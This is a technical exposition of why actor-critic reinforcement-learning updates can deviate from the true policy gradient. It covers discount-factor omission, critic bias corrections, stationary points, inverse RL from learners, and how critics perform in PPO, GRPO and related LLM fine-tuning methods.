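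Unequal cross-derivatives refute the 2007 claim that F is the gradient of a particular function of θ, but they do not show that a learner has no consistent direction or that it will do badly. To answer those questions, one has to look for a quantity that rises along the learner's paths and then check whether it still rises when the rewards change.

### Dropping a discount factor

The actor's updates can fail to follow any gradient even when the critic is exact. Many actor-critic methods use discounted values but omit part of the discounting from the actor's update, which biases its direction.

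In a task made of separate episodes, the discounted objective is the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward at step t. Its gradient is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q_γ(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where Q_γ is the discounted action value. Discounting enters twice. Q_γ discounts the rewards that come after an action, and the outer factor γᵗ gives less weight to decisions made late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would count for less than 1% of a decision at the start. Most implementations leave the outer factor out, so that late decisions count in full.

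Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, ask whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective. They prove that it equals

Σₛ d_γ(s) ∇V_γ(s)

where V_γ is the discounted state value, and d_γ(s) is the probability of starting in s plus 1 − γ times the expected number of later visits to s. If the weights d_γ(s) were constants, this would be the gradient of Σₛ d_γ(s)V_γ(s). But they depend on the policy, and the update omits their derivatives. This is the same kind of omission as in the two-state example, where the actor ignored the effect of its choices on the time spent in each state.

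Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to a second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns 1, the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. With x and y as the probabilities of the better action in the two states, each controlled by its own parameter, the update is

( γ x(1 − x) y, x y(1 − y) )

The two cross-derivatives differ by (1 − γ) x(1 − x) y(1 − y), which is never zero when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and x = y = ½, they are about 0.056 and 0.063. The update is therefore not the gradient of any function, even over a small region of parameters. The actor still raises both probabilities, which increases both the discounted and the undiscounted return, so the missing factor does no harm in this task.

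Nota and Thomas give another example, of the opposite kind. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing the first of two actions in every state. In the starting state, the first action earns 1 and the second earns −1. In the next state, the first action earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while the second earns 2 and leads to a reward of −100. The first action is better overall, and it is also better by the discounted objective with γ = 0, which counts only the first reward.

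With γ = 0, the starting state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second state contributes −4p(1 − p). The total is −2p(1 − p), so the actor learns to always choose the second action. The undiscounted return falls to −99 and the discounted return to −1, the lowest possible value for each. If the actor had kept the outer factor, it would have multiplied the second state's contribution by γ = 0 and learned the right policy.

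Because this example has only one parameter, its update is a gradient. The update is the derivative of −2p. The discounted objective is 2p − 1, and its negative has the same derivative, so the learner performs exact gradient descent on the quantity it was supposed to increase. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99 if the episodes are long enough. They argue that the shared parameter is realistic because it arises whenever a learner cannot tell states apart or uses a function approximator.

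The same issue arises in tasks without an end. Sutton and Barto's result that a policy's discounted value, averaged over the states it visits, equals J/(1 − γ) gives

J = (1 − γ) Σₛ d(s) V_γ(s)

An actor that weights states by d(s) and uses exact discounted action values has the expected update (1 − γ) Σₛ d(s)∇V_γ(s). This is again the gradient of J without the term for changes in d(s). In the original two-state example, the update works out as

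F = [ (3γ − 1)(p + q) / (2(1 − γ + γ(p + q))) ] ∇J

At p = q = ½ the multiplier is (3γ − 1)/2. It is 0.85 at γ = 0.9 and −½ at γ = 0, where it matches the multiplier for the critic that valued both states alike. For every policy the sign changes at γ = ⅓, so the actor approaches the best policy when γ is above ⅓ and the worst when γ is below it. F is not a gradient for any γ below 1 except ⅓, where the update vanishes.

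Relative to J, one could therefore treat a discount factor as another source of critic bias. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) takes this view, treating the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective rather than a faulty version of the discounted objective's gradient. This fits the two-state example, where the bias disappears as γ approaches 1.

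Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, had earlier shown that several popular natural actor-critic methods for discounted rewards give biased estimates of the natural gradient, although their designers had claimed the estimates were unbiased. He derived unbiased versions and argued that the bias makes the existing methods better suited to average reward. Nota and Thomas stress that this suitability is conditional. Thomas gave a sufficient condition, for tasks without an end, under which the biased updates follow the natural gradient of the average reward, but he did not prove that they do so in general.

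The distinction matters because researchers have often misdescribed these updates. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight algorithms omit the outer factor, but only one paper points this out. Two papers misstate which gradient the update estimates. A third, on soft actor-critic, cites Thomas for the claim that such methods optimise average reward, a stronger claim than his result supports.

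Nota and Thomas's own theorem concerns the plain expected update, with exact action values and data from the current policy. Most of the eight algorithms also change the update in other ways, such as by reusing old data or adding a reward for random behaviour. The theorem therefore does not settle what these algorithms optimise either, as Nota and Thomas make clear in a revision of October 2026. They note that methods without the outer factor have worked well in practice and regard the reason as an open question.

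### Estimating the bias and removing it

The formula e(θ) = −Σₛ ∇d(s)Δ(s) suggests a correction, but the actor cannot apply it directly because ∇d(s) is unknown. Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* by using the policy gradient theorem a second time.

They work with discounted rewards and keep the outer discounting, so their d is a discounted distribution over states and actions. For any critic, including a neural network that has not settled, they prove that the true gradient minus the actor's expected update is

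Σₛ,ₐ ∇d(s,a) δ(s,a)

where δ(s,a) is the critic's expected TD error after action a in state s. This is the discounted counterpart of −e(θ). It has the same form as the gradient of an average reward in which δ(s,a) has replaced the reward and stays fixed while the policy changes. A second critic can therefore learn the long-run value of the first critic's errors, and the actor can add the resulting policy gradient to its usual update. The correction encourages the policy to visit states and actions that the first critic underestimates and to avoid those that it overestimates.

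Wen and colleagues also observe that the uncorrected actor follows the gradient of the true objective with d held constant. This is correct for a single update, but each update changes d, so the next one follows the gradient of a slightly different objective. In the two-state example, each step increases its own objective while J falls throughout, so having an objective for each step does not mean that the learner optimises the same objective across steps.

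In a small grid world with four rooms, using tables for both the policy and the values, the corrected learner and the ordinary one reached similar final returns, but the ordinary one needed over 150,000 more steps. Soft actor-critic with the correction learned from less experience on all three simulated control tasks tested and reached a higher final return on one. Giving the ordinary critic ten updates for each actor update also helped considerably, though less than the second critic did.

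These results support the idea that the bias slows learning in practice, but the experiments were small, with three runs in the grid world and five on each control task. On the control tasks, the correction also depended on limiting the size of the errors passed to the second critic, because large errors made its training unstable. In the grid world, the first critic's table could represent the true values exactly, so its errors came from incomplete learning rather than limited features.

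Wen and colleagues propose another remedy, which treats the actor and critic as players in a game where the actor moves first and accounts for how the critic will respond. They prove that the actor then follows the true gradient, even with TD-style critic updates, if the critic has a separate entry for every state and action and learns from the current policy's data. The proof does not cover neural networks, and with them the method did about as well as ordinary soft actor-critic on the control tasks.

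A second critic cannot remove every bias. If both critics are linear, use the same features and learn by TD(0) from the current policy's data, the second corrects nothing. At the first critic's fixed point, its remaining TD errors are orthogonal to every feature, so the second critic's expected update is zero when all its weights are zero, and it settles there. To correct the two-state learner, the second critic would need a feature that distinguishes A from B, and with that feature the first critic could have represented the true values itself.

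## What reaching a stationary point does and does not show

Suppose the designer has removed the critic bias, so the actor follows the gradient of J exactly. The convergence theorems then imply that the gradient becomes small. This does not show that the learner optimises J, because a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy, and even a good policy may fit many rewards besides the one behind J.

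### From a small gradient to a good policy

Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem guarantees a small gradient only at some moments during a run, which may not include the moment when training stops. Finite-time results can have a similar gap. Xu, Wang and Liang (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyse an algorithm that returns the policy from a randomly chosen step of the run, not the last one.

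Even a gradient of exactly zero need not mark a peak. Suppose a learner chooses heads or tails twice in each round and earns 1 if the choices match, but its second choice cannot depend on its first. If x and y are the probabilities of heads, each set by its own logistic parameter, the expected reward is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) and its gradient is

( x(1 − x)(2y − 1), y(1 − y)(2x − 1) )

The gradient is zero at x = y = ½, where the learner earns an average of ½ per round, although always choosing heads would earn 1. This point is a saddle because raising both probabilities increases the reward, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it. An exact gradient path that starts at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 converges to this point, though noise would normally push a real learner off the path. If a single parameter set both probabilities, the reward would be x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = ½.

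The gradient can also be small because the policy has become almost deterministic. In the earlier two-state example, where p is the probability of going from A to B and q the probability of returning, the gradient of J is

( 2pq(1 − p)/(p + q)², −2pq(1 − q)/(p + q)² )

At p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the gradient's length is about 0.02, but J is 1.02 out of a maximum of 3. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the length is the same and J is 2.98. One therefore cannot tell from the gradient's length whether a policy is nearly the worst or nearly the best.

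Konda and Tsitsiklis's assumptions about the critic's features exclude both limits for this logistic policy, because the compatible features shrink toward zero as the policy becomes deterministic, as they did in the café example. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the features' mean squares are about 0.01 and 0.0001.

However, a small change to the policy removes this protection. Suppose the designer sets p = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^−θ₁) and defines q from θ₂ in the same way. Both probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, so rescaled features meet the assumptions, as in the café. The gradient still fades as θ₁ goes to minus infinity and θ₂ to plus infinity, where J approaches 1.10, the lowest value in the family (the highest is 2.90). The theorem's conclusion would therefore hold even if the learner drifted towards the worst policy. This is unlikely with an unbiased critic, because a step in the proof shows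 that J rises along the actor's average path.

### When a small gradient is enough

In the two-state example, one can calculate exactly how far J falls short of its best value:

3 − J = |∇J| / ( d(B) √((1 − p)² + (1 − q)²) )

where d(B) is the share of time in B. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the learner is in B only 1% of the time, and the shortfall is about 100 times the gradient. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the two are almost equal. A small gradient is good evidence of a good policy only if the learner often visits the states where a better policy would spend its time, and still tries different actions.

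Gradient domination is an inequality that bounds the shortfall by a constant times some power of the gradient's size. For the original logistic policy, if θ is confined so that p and q stay between 5% and 95%, the shortfall is at most about 28 times the gradient's size. Without such limits, no constant works for every policy.

The natural gradient partly avoids this problem because it does not shrink when the learner rarely visits a state. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, an exact critic gives a natural gradient of (2, −2). One can measure the distance to the best policy by −log(1 − q), which is zero when the learner always stays in B. Along the natural gradient, this distance falls at the rate

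2q/(p + q) = 3 − J

which is exactly the shortfall. The distance starts at 4.6 and cannot go below zero, so the shortfall, added up over all later time, is at most 4.6. Over the first 100 units of the actor's time, it therefore averages at most 0.046.

The argument extends to other softmax policies. The distance to the best policy, averaged over the states that the best policy visits, falls at a rate equal to the shortfall minus a critic error. This error is the average amount by which the critic underestimates the advantages of the best policy's actions in those states. If the error stays at δ, the argument does not rule out a lasting shortfall of δ. But the critic learns mostly from the states that the current policy visits, so it may be least accurate in the states that the best policy visits, where its accuracy matters most.

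Xu and colleagues showed that a natural actor-critic with discounted rewards can get within ε of a global optimum using a number of samples proportional to ε^(−4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many samples. Their ordinary actor-critic reaches a nearly stationary point at the same ε^(−2.5) rate as Wu and colleagues' learner.

Their critic fits sampled returns by regression on the compatible features, with a small penalty on large weights, so for a fixed policy it descends an objective. Because it doesn't bootstrap, it avoids the bias that bootstrapping causes, but the limited features and the penalty still introduce errors. In the two-state example, a penalty weight of 0.001 would change the natural gradient at p = 0.01 and q = 0.99 from (2, −2) to about (1.81, −0.18). The update still points uphill, but it changes the policy in B, the rarely visited state,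 much more slowly.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Two-Timescale Actor-Critic for Solving Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove a global result for a critic that does use TD learning. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard control problem in which a controller keeps a randomly disturbed system near zero by minimising a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. In one dimension, with state x and control u, the next state might be x + u plus noise, and the cost x² + u². The actor sets u to −Kx plus exploration noise and learns K.

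The average cost is not a convex function of K, but it has the gradient domination property. In this example, the system is stable for K between 0 and 2, and the natural gradient of the cost is proportional to

E = (1 + P)K − P, P = (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K))

If the disturbances and exploration together have variance 1, the cost exceeds the optimum by at most 1.17E²/(1 + P). This problem therefore has no region where the gradient is small but the cost is high. At K = 1 the bound is 0.39, and the true excess is 0.38. If E is 0.02, the excess is at most about 0.0002 for any K.

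In this problem, the critic can also represent the action value exactly, apart from a constant, because the action value is a quadratic function of the state and control, and the critic's features are their squares and products. Once the critic settles, it adds no bias, so the only remaining errors come from its lag and the noise. Chen and colleagues show that the learner needs a number of samples proportional to ε^(−2.5) to get within ε of the best cost. They compare this with an earlier method by Yang and colleagues (2019), which updates the critic many times between actor steps and needs a number proportional to ε^(−5), or 32 times as many samples each time ε is halved.

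Panda and Bhatnagar's 2026 bound assumes that the objective J is strongly concave. If its minimum curvature is m, J is at most |∇J|²/(2m) below its maximum. If a learner stops where the critic bias e(θ) cancels the gradient, J is therefore at most |e(θ)|²/(2m) below its maximum. This guarantee is much stronger than the one stationarity alone gives, but few realistic problems have a strongly concave J.

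### Many rewards fit the same stationary point

Suppose an observer knows the policy and the environment but not the reward, and assumes that it has the form

r(s,a) = Σₖ ωₖ fₖ(s,a)

with known features fₖ and unknown weights ωₖ. J is linear in the weights, so its gradient is M(θ)ω, where the matrix M(θ) has one row for each policy parameter and one column for each weight. Setting this gradient to zero gives a set of linear equations.

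If a nonzero ω solves these equations, so does every multiple of it, including −ω, so a zero gradient is not enough to distinguish maximising a reward from minimising it. If there are more weights than policy parameters, nonzero solutions must exist.

Suppose the four rewards in the two-state example, for staying and moving in each state, are unknown. If p and q are strictly between 0 and 1, every solution has the same form: staying earns c in either state, moving to B earns c − h, and moving back earns c + h, where c and h can be any numbers. Every policy then earns c on average, so the observer would have to conclude that the choice of policy makes no difference to the average reward.

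Real training more often ends close to a deterministic policy, where the entries of M are so small that almost any moderate reward nearly satisfies the equations. At p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the gradient has length 0.02 under the original rewards and 0.08 if both of B's rewards are lowered by 10. Both gradients are small, but the policy is nearly the worst under the original rewards and nearly the best under the changed ones.

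Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. Pirotta and Restelli (2016) proposed a method based directly on stationarity, called gradient inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as choosing the reward weights that make the expert's policy gradient as small as possible. Weights of zero would always achieve this, so the method also needs a rule that excludes them, such as requiring the weights to sum to 1. This fixes the scale but leaves other ambiguities, and the result still depends on which features and restrictions the observer chose.

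The review *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later extension, Σ-GIRL, for demonstrations from several experts who may have different rewards. Σ-GIRL uses only recorded demonstrations and groups the experts while estimating a reward for each group.

### Inferring a reward from successive updates

A learner's route gives more information than its resting point. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update follows the gradient of discounted return:

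θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜ M(θₜ) ω

where αₜ is the learner's step size. The left side is not zero, so the equations distinguish ω from −ω, and they also determine its scale if the step sizes are known. With enough updates, and if no combination of weights leaves them all unchanged, least squares gives a unique answer.

In the two-state example, one exact update from p = q = ½, divided by the step size, is (¼, −¼). From this, the observer can correctly infer that staying in B gives 2 more reward than staying in A, and that the extra rewards for moving instead of staying cancel over a round trip. The observer still does not know the values of c and h from the previous section, but they do not affect which policies are better in this environment.

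An observer usually sees actions, not policy parameters or step sizes. Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm, LOGEL, first finds the parameters that make each stage's observed actions most likely, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the reward weights. Their analysis shows that errors in the estimated gradients can leave a bias that more learning steps do not remove, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

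The first test of LOGEL used a grid world with five regions, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The observer knew the policy parameters. It could recover the weights from one learning step when it had enough data to estimate the gradient accurately, but it needed several steps when it had only five short trajectories per step.

When the observer also had to estimate the policy parameters, LOGEL recovered the weights from four learners, including one that used Q-learning, which does not follow a policy gradient. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues (2019) failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL on two of the others.

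Ramponi and colleagues then tested LOGEL on two simulated robots, Hopper and Reacher. The learners used proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method. LOGEL inferred a reward from steps 10 to 20, because earlier steps were too noisy, and a new learner trained on that reward. Over ten runs, LOGEL found a useful reward in both tasks, though the new learner improved more slowly on Reacher. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on Hopper. These experiments show that the inferred rewards can reproduce good behaviour, which is a weaker result than recovering the original reward.

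The experiments did not include a learner with a deliberately poor critic, and the method could give wrong results for such a learner. In the two-state example, an actor whose critic assigns both states the same value has an expected update of (−⅛, ⅛) at p = q = ½. An observer who assumed this was the gradient of J would infer that the reward for staying in B is 1 lower than for staying in A, when it is actually 2 higher.

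An observer who knew the step sizes would detect the mistake from further updates. The inferred difference is −(p + q), which changes with the policy, so no single reward fits all the updates. But if the observer also estimates a separate step size for each update, those estimates can compensate for the changing factor. The inferred reward then favours staying in A and fits perfectly, so checking how well it fits the learner's path would not reveal the critic's error.

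### The resting pair as an equilibrium

Another way to describe the end of learning is to name the pair (θ*, v*) at which the actor's and the critic's expected updates are both zero. This pair need not include a stationary point of J. In the café, with a critic that has only the compatible feature, the actor's expected update for a probability p of descaling is

F = p(1 − p)/(1 + p) × [ λ(8 + 2p)/(1 + λp) − 2 ]

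At λ = ¼ this is zero for every p, so every policy belongs to a resting pair, even though J ranges from 2 to 5. At λ = 0.2 the actor learns to stop descaling, and at λ = 0.3 it learns always to descale. This reversal follows from the two equations for the pair but not from J, because changing λ does not change the rewards or the available policies.

In a game equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its choice alone. A resting actor and critic fit this description awkwardly when the critic learns by TD, because the critic's target contains its own estimates. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by giving each part an objective. The actor maximises the critic's estimate of the return, and the critic minimises its mean squared error.

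They then treat the two parts as a leader and a follower, a structure known as a Stackelberg game. The follower updates as usual, but the leader's gradient includes an extra term for how the follower will respond. When the actor leads, it follows

∇θJ̃ − (∇θ∇ᵥL)(∇ᵥ²L)⁻¹∇ᵥJ̃

where J̃ is the critic's estimate of the return and L is the critic's error.

The extra term can change which policies are equilibria. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and the actor chooses the first with probability x. The critic stores a single number for both actions, which settles at x. An ordinary actor treats this number as fixed, so it acts as a baseline. The expected update is then zero, and every policy is an equilibrium. The leader's extra term is x(1 − x), which is the true gradient, so the leader learns to choose the first action. The rewards, the critic and the two objectives are the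 same in both cases.

*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) cites a theorem by Başar and Olsder that a leader does better than in an ordinary equilibrium if the follower always has a unique best response. For an actor, however, doing better means a higher estimate from the critic. That improves J only if the settled critic's average estimate rises with the true return, as it does in this example.

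The game description also allows for cycles, which are impossible for a learner whose average path always climbs a single function. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the actor chooses a number θ and earns −θ²/5 in a single step, and the critic estimates this reward as vθ. At θ = v = 0.5, the ordinary actor increases θ at a rate of 0.5 because the critic wrongly rates larger numbers higher. The critic lowers v, but it learns slowly when θ is near zero, so the actor overshoots. In their simulation, the pair circles repeatedly before settling at zero. The leader's gradient at the same starting point is −0.8, so the leader moves towards zero immediately.

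Zheng and colleagues prove that their method converges if it starts close enough to a stable equilibrium at which the follower's best response is unique. The theorem doesn't cover their example, because at θ = 0 the critic's error is zero for every v, so the best response is not unique.

In experiments on simulated control tasks, learners with a leading actor did at least as well as the ordinary versions. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, a leading actor with one critic update per step did better than an ordinary actor with 80. The advantage was smaller for soft actor-critic, whose actor also receives a reward for randomness. In the one-step example, adding such a reward made the ordinary and leading actors behave similarly, which suggests that the reward can reduce cycling even when the actor's update does not account for the critic's response.

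## How strongly the critic steers in present-day algorithms

Current algorithms differ in how much a learned critic determines the direction of the actor's updates. Some have no critic, some use one mainly as a baseline, which cannot bias the actor, and some train the actor to maximise the critic's output directly. The more an algorithm relies on the critic's estimates instead of sampled rewards, the more the critic's errors affect the policy the actor ends up with.

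### Comparing samples instead of learning values

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer is a separate episode, so J here is the expected reward per answer.

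Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer i the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each token in those two gets 1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 performed well with this method. *GR2PO* (2026) extends the idea to continuous robot control, partly because an actor's performance depends so heavily on the quality of its critic.

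The group mean acts as a baseline. It includes the answer's own reward, but Wei and colleagues show that this only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged.

Dividing by σ does change the direction. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and the groups are large. The advantage is then 1/σ higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so the expected update for the prompt is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in this simple form still climbs a definite function, although not quite J, which contains p itself. Relative to J, a prompt that the model gets right one time in ten has 1.67 times as much weight as one it gets right half the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. The distortion can be much larger when rewards are continuous. In one of Wei and colleagues' pendulum tasks, the spread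 of rewards eventually differed between groups by a factor of several hundred, and the version with the division fell behind the one without it.

GRPO's main drawback is noise, because it gives every token in a correct answer the same credit, including tokens that made no difference. Only averaging over many answers separates the useful tokens from the rest.

### PPO and the choice of λ

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which earlier language-model training mostly used, has a critic. Its actor maximises the average of

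min{ ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) Â }

where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the learner collected the data. The range from 0.8 to 1.2 is a common choice. At the start of each round ρ is 1, and the gradient is the average of Â ∇log π, as in the policy gradient theorem. As the actor takes further steps on the same data, clipping removes the incentive to make a good action more than 20% likelier. This limits how far the policy moves in each round, but it does not correct an advantage with the wrong sign.

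The advantage comes from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up TD errors with geometrically falling weights. Without discounting,

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Let ε(s) be the critic's estimate minus the true value. Collecting the terms that contain ε gives the error in the advantage:

−ε(sₜ) + (1 − λ) [ ε(sₜ₊₁) + λε(sₜ₊₂) + λ²ε(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

The first term depends only on the present state, so it is a baseline and drops out of the expected update. The bracket depends on later states, which the action influences, so its errors can change the direction of that update. At λ = 1 the bracket has no weight, so the critic is only a baseline and Â is the sampled return minus V̂(sₜ).

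With the crude café critic, GAE gives the same expected update as Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor with only compatible features. The expected update is 0.63 at λ = 0.95, close to the true slope of 0.67, but it has the wrong sign when λ is below ¼.

A λ that is safe in a short task may not be safe in a long one. For the first token of a 1,000-token answer, λ = 0.95 gives the sampled reward a direct weight of 0.95⁹⁹⁹, less than 10⁻²², so the critic's estimates for the next few dozen tokens supply almost all of the advantage. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to this decay of the reward signal and to badly initialised critics. Its method, VC-PPO, trains the critic before the actor and uses a separate λ for each. *VAPO* (2025), which adopts both changes, gives VC-PPO's values as 1.0 for the critic and 0.95 for the actor.

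When λ = 1, training the critic for a fixed policy is gradient descent on its squared error, and only the actor's advantage still uses bootstrapping.

VAPO also makes the actor's λ depend on the length H of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

For long answers, the sampled return then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, regardless of their length. This weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

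### How well learned critics predict

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's critics on mathematical reasoning. For their largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B, they estimated the true value of each intermediate step by sampling 256 continuations and averaging the rewards. They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at giving the best step its highest estimate.

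The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which would usually suggest that they were well trained. Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the spread of the returns G:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂)/Var(G)

A simple example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that identifies only which half a problem belongs to, and predicts that half's success rate at every step, has an explained variance of 0.81 but gives no information about which next step is better. Explained variance increases when the critic distinguishes states of any kind, but the actor needs a critic that distinguishes the consequences of different actions.

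In Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO runs, these errors made learning noisier but did not bias the actor, because λ was 1. VinePPO replaces the critic with the average reward of nine sampled continuations from each intermediate step. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer on a 7-billion-parameter one. The extra sampling slowed each update, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy about 3 and 1.5 times faster, respectively.

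Ranking errors matter more when the advantage is a difference between two of the critic's estimates. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains language models to use tools by scoring each segment of a trajectory as the critic's estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start. On held-out trajectories, its critics reached an explained variance of 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a larger one. Critics that predict outcomes this well can still get the sign of a difference wrong, as the example above shows. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that explained variance also depends on how much returns vary under each policy, so a method with a higher figure does not necessarily have a more accurate critic.

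Even a critic that serves only as a baseline can do serious harm. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, trained a language model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For about the first 150 training steps, the critic predicted returns less accurately than a constant would have, and the success rate stayed low and unstable. In their analysis, where λ is 1,

EV = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R)

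where P_A is the variance of the critic's error, P_B the variance of the true values across states, and R the remaining randomness of the returns. A negative value therefore means that the critic adds more noise than a constant baseline would. In a separate test on the grid game FrozenLake, they added random noise to the output of a trained critic. Performance fell as the noise grew, and it collapsed when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, about twenty times the typical value of a state. Noise of this kind does not depend on the action, so it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but a learner with a limited number of samples may never get close to that expectation.

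Pan and colleagues' method uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise. On Sokoban it solved 60% of the puzzles, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics the scores were much closer, at 42% for their method, 37% for PPO and 38% for GRPO.

Later critics have generally performed about as well as group-based methods. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), VC-PPO averaged 50.85% over three runs on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.96% for GRPO. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several fixes, including training the critic on complete returns and keeping its predictions within the possible range of rewards. With a single answer per prompt, the method matched or exceeded group-based training on mathematics and on tasks graded by rubric. The paper attributes earlier instability to poor design rather than to the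 use of a critic.

### Does the update follow the gradient?

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that the updates of deep policy-gradient methods correlated poorly with the true gradient and that their critics failed to fit the true value function. A poor correlation can come from bias or from sampling noise, and collecting more data removes only the noise.

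Wei and colleagues separate the two. They measure how well an update points along the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine between the average update and the true gradient, and ν measures the noise of a single trajectory relative to the average update. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but cannot raise the cosine above c.

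They tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. At each of many points in training, they estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories. The formula predicted the measured cosines well, with a median error of 0.003 for the half-cheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum.

For the half-cheetah with 200 actions per episode, the group-based estimator had a ν of about 4,000. With that ν, the formula gives a cosine of only 0.125 at 64 trajectories per update, but 0.97 at 65,536, even if the estimator has no bias. The poor correlations of 2018 are therefore not enough to show that an actor follows the wrong direction on average.

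Wei and colleagues also found bias. In the half-cheetah task, c was lower for PPO than for the group-based estimator in every comparison from update 500 onwards. In return, PPO usually had less noise, with a lower ν in 66 of 90 comparisons. The versions that relied most on the critic's estimates also lost the most alignment as training went on.

If this account is right, strong bootstrapping should help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy (%) on five benchmarks over three runs. A smaller α means more reliance on the critic.

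| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

With 4 answers per update, every version of PPO beats GRPO. With 1,024, only the version with α = 0.1 is clearly behind, and it remains behind when the batch is quadrupled again. This is expected if the critic has a bias that more data cannot remove. The evidence is indirect, though, because Wei and colleagues measured the relevant gradients only in the control tasks. Language-model training also reuses slightly old data and rescales the gradient, which weakens the relationship between the cosine and progress.

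They also compared critics with and without access to a reference solution. At the last token of an answer, the critic with access explained 97% of the variance in returns, and the critic without it explained 53%. The resulting actors' validation accuracies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. This comparison used α = 1.5, so the actor depended relatively little on either critic.

### Actors that climb the critic

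The actors described so far learn from rewards as well as estimates. In the deep deterministic policy gradient method (DDPG), designed for continuous actions such as the torque on a robot's joint, rewards affect the actor only through the critic. The actor outputs a single action a = μ_θ(s), and a neural-network critic estimates Q(s,a). The actor follows

E[ ∇ₐQ̂(s,a) ∇_θ μ_θ(s) ], with a = μ_θ(s)

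so it changes each action in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. Adding the same amount to the estimates of all actions in a state makes no difference. Any error in how the estimate changes with the action goes straight into the actor's update.

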